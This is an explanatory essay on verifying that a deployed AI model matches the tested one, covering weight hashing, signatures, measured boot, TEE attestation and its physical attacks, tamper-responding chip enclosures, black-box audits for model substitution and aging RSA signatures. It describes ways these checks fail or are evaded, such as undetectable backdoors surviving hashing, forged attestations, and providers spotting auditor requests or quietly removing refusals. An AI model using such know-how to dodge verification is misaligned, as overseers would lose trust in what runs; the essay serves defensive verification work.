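A digital seal can be far harder to forge than a metal one, but like a metal one, it works only if someone checks it against a trustworthy record. Suppose a hospital has read a good test report on a model and wants to know whether that same model is answering its requests. The evidence comes in several steps.

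### Hashing the weights

The developer starts by computing a hash of the file that holds the weights. A common hash function, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit code. Changing a single weight among 70 billion gives a completely different code. To alter the file without changing its hash, someone would have to try about 2^256 versions, which no computer can do. If the hash of the file on the hospital's server matches the one in the test report, that file is almost certainly identical to the one tested.

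A matching hash doesn't show that the original file was safe. If the original contained a backdoor, perhaps one that no efficient inspection can find, every exact copy contains it too. A hash of the weights file also doesn't normally cover the system prompt, the filters or the program that runs the model, so the developer should hash those as well and list all the hashes together.

Making two files with the same hash is easier than making one that matches an existing file's hash, because any matching pair will do. This still takes about 2^128 tries with SHA-256, but researchers can do it on ordinary computers with MD5, an older function. A dishonest developer could submit one file from an MD5 pair for testing and run the other, so the hospital should check which hash function the report used.

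A hash also doesn't show whether a change is trivial or serious. Companies often quantise a model, which means storing its weights less precisely so that it costs less to run. The quantised model may behave almost identically to the original, but its hash will be completely different, and the hospital would need new tests to know whether its safeguards still work.

### Signing the hash

An attacker who can replace the weights on a download page can probably replace the hash printed beside them. A digital signature prevents this as long as the attacker doesn't have the developer's signing key. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the standard definition, which has three algorithms:

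- Gen creates a secret signing key and a public verification key.
- Sign uses the signing key to produce a signature on a message, in this case the list of hashes.
- Verify uses the verification key to check whether a signature is valid for that message.

Genuine signatures must always pass verification, and a forger must have almost no chance of producing a valid signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on as many other messages as they like.

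A valid signature therefore shows only that somebody with the signing key signed exactly this list, not that they had tested the model or were still authorized to use the key. The hospital also needs to get the verification key from somewhere other than the download page.

Signatures don't expire on their own, so after the developer fixes a weakness and releases a new version, an attacker could reinstall the old one and its signature would still pass. One defence is a monotonic counter, hardware that can only count upwards. The machine stores the latest version number there and refuses any version with a lower number.

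### Measured boot

Even if the right file is on the disk, the machine may load something else. Measured boot makes a record of what it loads. When the machine starts, a small first program hashes the second program before running it, the second hashes the third, and so on. A security chip combines these hashes in a register, a small store that programs can't set directly:

new value = hash(old value, followed by the hash of the next program).

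The register starts at a fixed value when the machine is switched on. If an attacker has replaced the third program, the second program adds the replacement's hash to the register before the replacement runs. The replacement can add more hashes afterwards, but it can't remove its own, because it would have to find an input that returns the register to the expected value.

If the final value matches the expected one, the machine loaded the expected programs in the expected order. This conclusion assumes the first program is sound, since nothing measures it. An attacker may also take over a program through a flaw after it has loaded, without changing the file or the record. A model's weights usually load after startup, so the record covers them only if the program that runs the model hashes them too.

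Measured boot only leaves evidence for somebody to check. It doesn't stop anything from running, unlike secure boot, a related method that refuses programs without a valid signature.

### Trusted execution and attestation

Whoever runs a server normally controls its operating system, and can use it to read or change anything in memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area protected by the processor, where a program's memory is encrypted and the operating system can't access it. Intel and AMD build TEEs into server processors, and Nvidia offers a similar feature for the graphics processors that run AI models. *TEE.fail*, a paper by researchers who broke these protections, says TEEs are supposed to keep data private and computation correct on servers that the user doesn't control.

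The hospital can't see from a distance whether the server uses a TEE, so it asks for a remote attestation. This is a statement signed by the hardware about which software it has loaded, and a typical exchange goes like this:

1. The hospital sends a fresh random number.
2. The processor measures the software in the TEE. It signs the measurement together with the random number and a new public encryption key, whose private half exists only inside the TEE.
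3. The hospital checks the signature, using a certificate from the processor's manufacturer.
4. It compares the measurement with the one it expects for the tested system.
5. It encrypts its requests with the public key from step 2.

The hospital sends a random number that the attestation report must include, which prevents the server's operator from replaying an old report. The hospital then encrypts its requests with the public key in the report, so that only the attested software can read them. This last step is easy to leave out, but without it the operator could show a valid report from one machine and send the hospital's requests to another.

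A valid attestation, used this way, shows that a genuine processor loaded the expected software and that the requests reach it. The hospital still has to know which measurement to expect. If the operator supplies it, the hospital learns only that the machine matches the operator's description. The expected measurement should come from the testers, or from someone who has built the software from its published source code and obtained the same measurement.

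Attestation can't show that the software is good. If the program has a flaw that lets an attacker change the system prompt, the attestation report will still be correct. Attestation also depends on the processor's signing key staying secret.

### Attacks on protected processors

In 2025, researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat these protections cheaply. In an attack called Battering RAM, a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham extracted sensitive data from protected servers using a module that cost less than €50. Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Purdue University developed another attack, WireTap. Both attacks worked on servers with an older type of memory. In October, the WireTap team announced TEE.fail, which also works on servers with the current type.

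All of these attacks require someone to attach hardware inside the machine. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports that a TEE.fail attacker must also control the core of the operating system, and describes an attack that takes about three minutes. Earlier work put the cost of suitable equipment at around $170,000, but the TEE.fail equipment cost roughly $1,000, which a dishonest employee could afford.

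The attacks can expose private data, but the damage to attestation matters more here. SecurityWeek reports that TEE.fail can extract attestation keys, which attackers can use to run AI workloads with no TEE protection. The researchers did this and still passed Nvidia's attestation check, so a customer would have received a validly signed but false statement that the workload was protected.

In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it doesn't plan to provide mitigations, because its technology isn't meant to resist physical attacks. Intel also regards such attacks as out of scope. Its *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and its Xeon 6 line as vulnerable to the new attack. KU Leuven calls what it found a fundamental flaw in the hardware, so a software update is unlikely to remove it.

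Some flaws in TEEs can be repaired. In February 2025, as the security blog Unmitigated Risk recounts, Google disclosed that AMD processors used an insecure hash when checking signatures on microcode, the low-level instructions inside the chip, so someone could load malicious microcode that AMD had never approved. AMD then issued an update. After a repair like this, a customer can refuse attestations from processors that haven't installed the update, if the attestations include the version number.

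Leaving physical attacks out of scope is a problem because customers often want attestation as protection against the company that runs the servers, and that company has physical access. A hospital worried about outside hackers, or about a careless engineer loading the wrong model, still gets a lot from attestation. A government inspector who suspects an AI company of running a forbidden model on its own machines gets much less. For the inspector, the claim has to include an assumption like this one:

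If nobody has physically attacked the processor or stolen its attestation key, the software with this measurement is loaded in its TEE.

The inspector could support that assumption with guards, cameras or seals on the server cabinets. That brings back Johnston's problem, though an attacker would have to defeat both the seals and the TEE. A manufacturer can also revoke a stolen attestation key, but only after someone discovers the theft.

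### What FIPS 140-3 requires

Signing keys have long needed protection from physical tampering. The main US standard for equipment that holds them is FIPS 140-3, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued in 2019. It has four security levels, and Weingart's three types of protection appear at different points in it.

| Level | Physical protection | What happens if someone opens the device | Who may operate it |
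|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial components | Nothing | No proof of identity needed |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or pick-resistant locks | The attack should leave visible traces | Anyone who proves they hold a permitted role |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, with sensors on doors and removable covers | The device erases its unprotected keys | Named individuals who prove their identity |
| 4 | Sensors around the whole device | The device erases its unprotected keys, whichever side the attacker comes from | Named individuals who give at least two kinds of proof |

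Level 4 devices must also protect themselves against abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers use to make a chip malfunction. At Level 3, the maker can instead use tests to show that such conditions don't expose the keys.

At Levels 3 and 4 the device responds by itself, which makes them more suitable for places where nobody is watching.

FIPS 140-3 covers only the cryptographic module, the part that performs encryption and signing. An AI company could keep its signing key in a Level 4 module and run its models on unprotected graphics processors in the same cabinet. It could then truthfully claim Level 4 protection for the key, but the rating would not cover the models.

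Weingart described an earlier version of this standard as due for review every five years. NIST issued the next version in 2001 and the one after that 18 years later.

### Tamper-responding AI chips

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called flexHEG, in which each AI chip would share a sealed protective enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. The guarantee processor would sit between the AI chip and everything outside, where it could monitor all the data and instructions going in and out, sign statements about them, and enforce rules on what the AI chip does. Several AI chips could also share one enclosure.

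If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would trigger the erasure of all secrets on both chips, including the key for signing statements. Optionally, the design can also destroy the AI chip by blowing many microscopic fuses. This threat should deter attackers better than the self-destruction in SEAM, which ruins one copy of a model while the attacker keeps a backup. If the signing key has never existed outside the enclosure, the attacker has no backup to restore it from.

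A flexHEG enclosure would address the gap that the 2025 attacks exposed, because the memory would be inside it and anyone attaching hardware to the memory would first have to get past the sensors. The verifier would then need to trust the enclosure instead of the building's owner, which is a big advantage if the owner is under suspicion.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a technical companion report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, examines both processors with the mechanism built in and ways to retrofit existing ones. One option uses the network interface, the component through which a chip exchanges data with other chips, to do this job. That would be easier to add to existing designs, but it could monitor only the data that passes through the network connection.

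The engineering is unfinished. AI chips give off far more heat than the hardware that such enclosures usually protect, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that removing this heat must not weaken the barrier. It describes one possible sensor that would fill the enclosure with radio waves and detect changes in how they reflect, since a hole would probably alter the pattern. It also predicts that existing components, including TEEs, would attract more attackers once they protected something this important.

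False alarms could be expensive too. Suppose an operator has 100,000 enclosures, and vibration or heat triggers each one once in a thousand years on average. About 100 enclosures a year would then erase their keys without being attacked. If a false alarm also destroyed the chip, operators would have a strong incentive to ask for less sensitive sensors, which might miss real attacks.

However good the enclosure is, whoever may sign updates to the guarantee processor's software would remain in the trusted base.

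### Audits based on answers alone

Most people who use a model over the internet pay for a named model and receive only text, with no attestation. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider might, on purpose or by accident, instead run a smaller model from the same family, a quantised version, a fine-tuned version or a different company's model. An auditor sends requests and tries to work out from the answers which model wrote them.

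Honest providers don't all run a model in the same way. They may use different software or a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are. An auditor whose test treats every difference as a substitution will accuse honest providers, but a test that tolerates all these differences may miss real substitutions.

A provider can make detection harder by using the cheaper model for only some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this case by looking for individual answers that are unusual for the advertised model at every plausible temperature, rather than comparing average behaviour. The researchers tested the method on 26 honest services offering two open-weight models and on six substitute models, collecting 143,955 responses.

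The false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% for every honest service. When the provider substituted another model for 10% of requests, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Rival tests, when adjusted to tolerate the same honest differences, detected none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests.

A positive result from such a test is still a weak basis for an accusation. Suppose an auditor checks 100 providers, of which five swap models for 10% of requests. At a detection rate of 69% and a false-alarm rate of 6.9%, the expected results are

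5 × 0.69 ≈ 3.5 correct accusations, and

95 × 0.069 ≈ 6.6 false ones.

About two thirds of the accused would be innocent. Most honest services may have false-alarm rates below the maximum, which would lower that share. Testing the accused again would also help, but less than it seems to, because an honest provider with an unusual setup may fail every time for the same reason. A positive result is better treated as a reason to ask the provider for stronger evidence.

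Rare substitutions are much harder to find. If a provider swaps models for one request in 1,000, a random sample of 200 requests will include none of the swapped ones about 82% of the time.

A provider who can recognise the auditor's requests may send all of them to the right model. Audits should therefore look like ordinary use and come from ordinary accounts. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that methods relying only on output or style are often not very robust against realistic model substitution. It uses the summaries of a model's reasoning that some services show to users. These give the auditor something else to examine, but the auditor still depends on text from the provider.

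The most worrying swap for safeguards may be the hardest to detect. A provider could fine-tune the advertised model to stop refusing requests on one dangerous subject. Its answers on other subjects might hardly change, so an audit designed to find cheaper substitutes would probably pass it. To check that safeguard, an auditor has to test it directly on the live service.

### How signatures age

Signed files, attestations and the statements from a guarantee processor all depend on signatures that nobody can forge. RSA signatures with 1,024-bit keys met this requirement when people began using them, but they no longer do.

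RSA's security depends on the difficulty of factoring, or finding the two prime numbers that multiply to a given large number. In September 2026, a team at the AI company Cognition factored a 260-digit number, known as RSA-260, using roughly $400,000 of computing. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) estimates that factoring a 1,024-bit key would cost about $30 million. Most criminals couldn't afford that, but a government could.

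Forging a signature can take much less computation than recovering the key. TechSpot's *Researchers forged RSA signatures without ever cracking the key* (2026) reports that, the same month, another group forged signatures for a 1,024-bit key without recovering it. Google DeepMind's AI agents then repeated the attack with improved software. Antipov's *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA* (2026) describes their results, which were published in November. One forgery took 391 core-years (a core-year is one processor core working for a year), compared with 1,380 in the earlier experiment. Factoring the key directly would take at least 500,000 core-years, more than 1,000 times as much as the agents' forgery.

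The attack needs about four billion responses from the signing service, which must sign data that the attacker chooses. It doesn't apply if the service computes the hash of each message itself. The earlier group had carried it out on a hardware security module, the kind of device that FIPS 140-3 covers. Sensors that erase the key when somebody opens the case would not have helped, because the attackers left the case closed and the key inside. DeepMind's agents used a software imitation of such a device, and neither experiment attacked a system in real use.

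NIST has long disallowed new signatures with 1,024-bit keys, but it still lets people verify old ones. A valid result is now weaker evidence of who signed a file and when. If a file has a valid 1,024-bit signature dated 2009, the developer may have signed it then, or someone may have forged it last month. An independent record showing that the signature existed in 2009 would rule out a recent forgery, so it is worth keeping such records before anyone needs them.

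In early November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that RSA keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure. On 2 December, the US National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods designed to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. It cited recent discoveries by AI companies that affect some systems now in use. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare. Prince, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that the problem concerns anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

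Anthropic and OpenAI, whose unreleased models found the weaknesses, say they pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies are moving their systems to the new methods by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned. The change may be slow for attestation, because Intel's and AMD's processors sign their reports with elliptic-curve keys, and replacing a key built into a chip is harder than updating a website.

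New signature methods can have weaknesses too. An Anthropic researcher working with the company's Mythos Preview model found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a future post-quantum signature standard, that halves its effective key size. Halving a key from 128 bits to 64, for example, cuts the number of guesses needed to break it from 2^128 to 2^64, a reduction of far more than half. The selection process gave researchers time to find the problem before anyone had to rely on HAWK.

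*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) stresses agility, the ability to replace one cryptographic method with another quickly, because nobody knows which method will fail next. Agility creates a risk for a sealed AI system. If a machine can accept a new verification key, whoever controls that process can make it accept software signed by someone else. A machine that can never accept a new key avoids this risk, but its seal will fail when its signature method does. Developers can reduce the risk by requiring two people to approve a new key and by signing each release with both an old method and a post-quantum one. If the machine requires both signatures, a forger has to break both methods.
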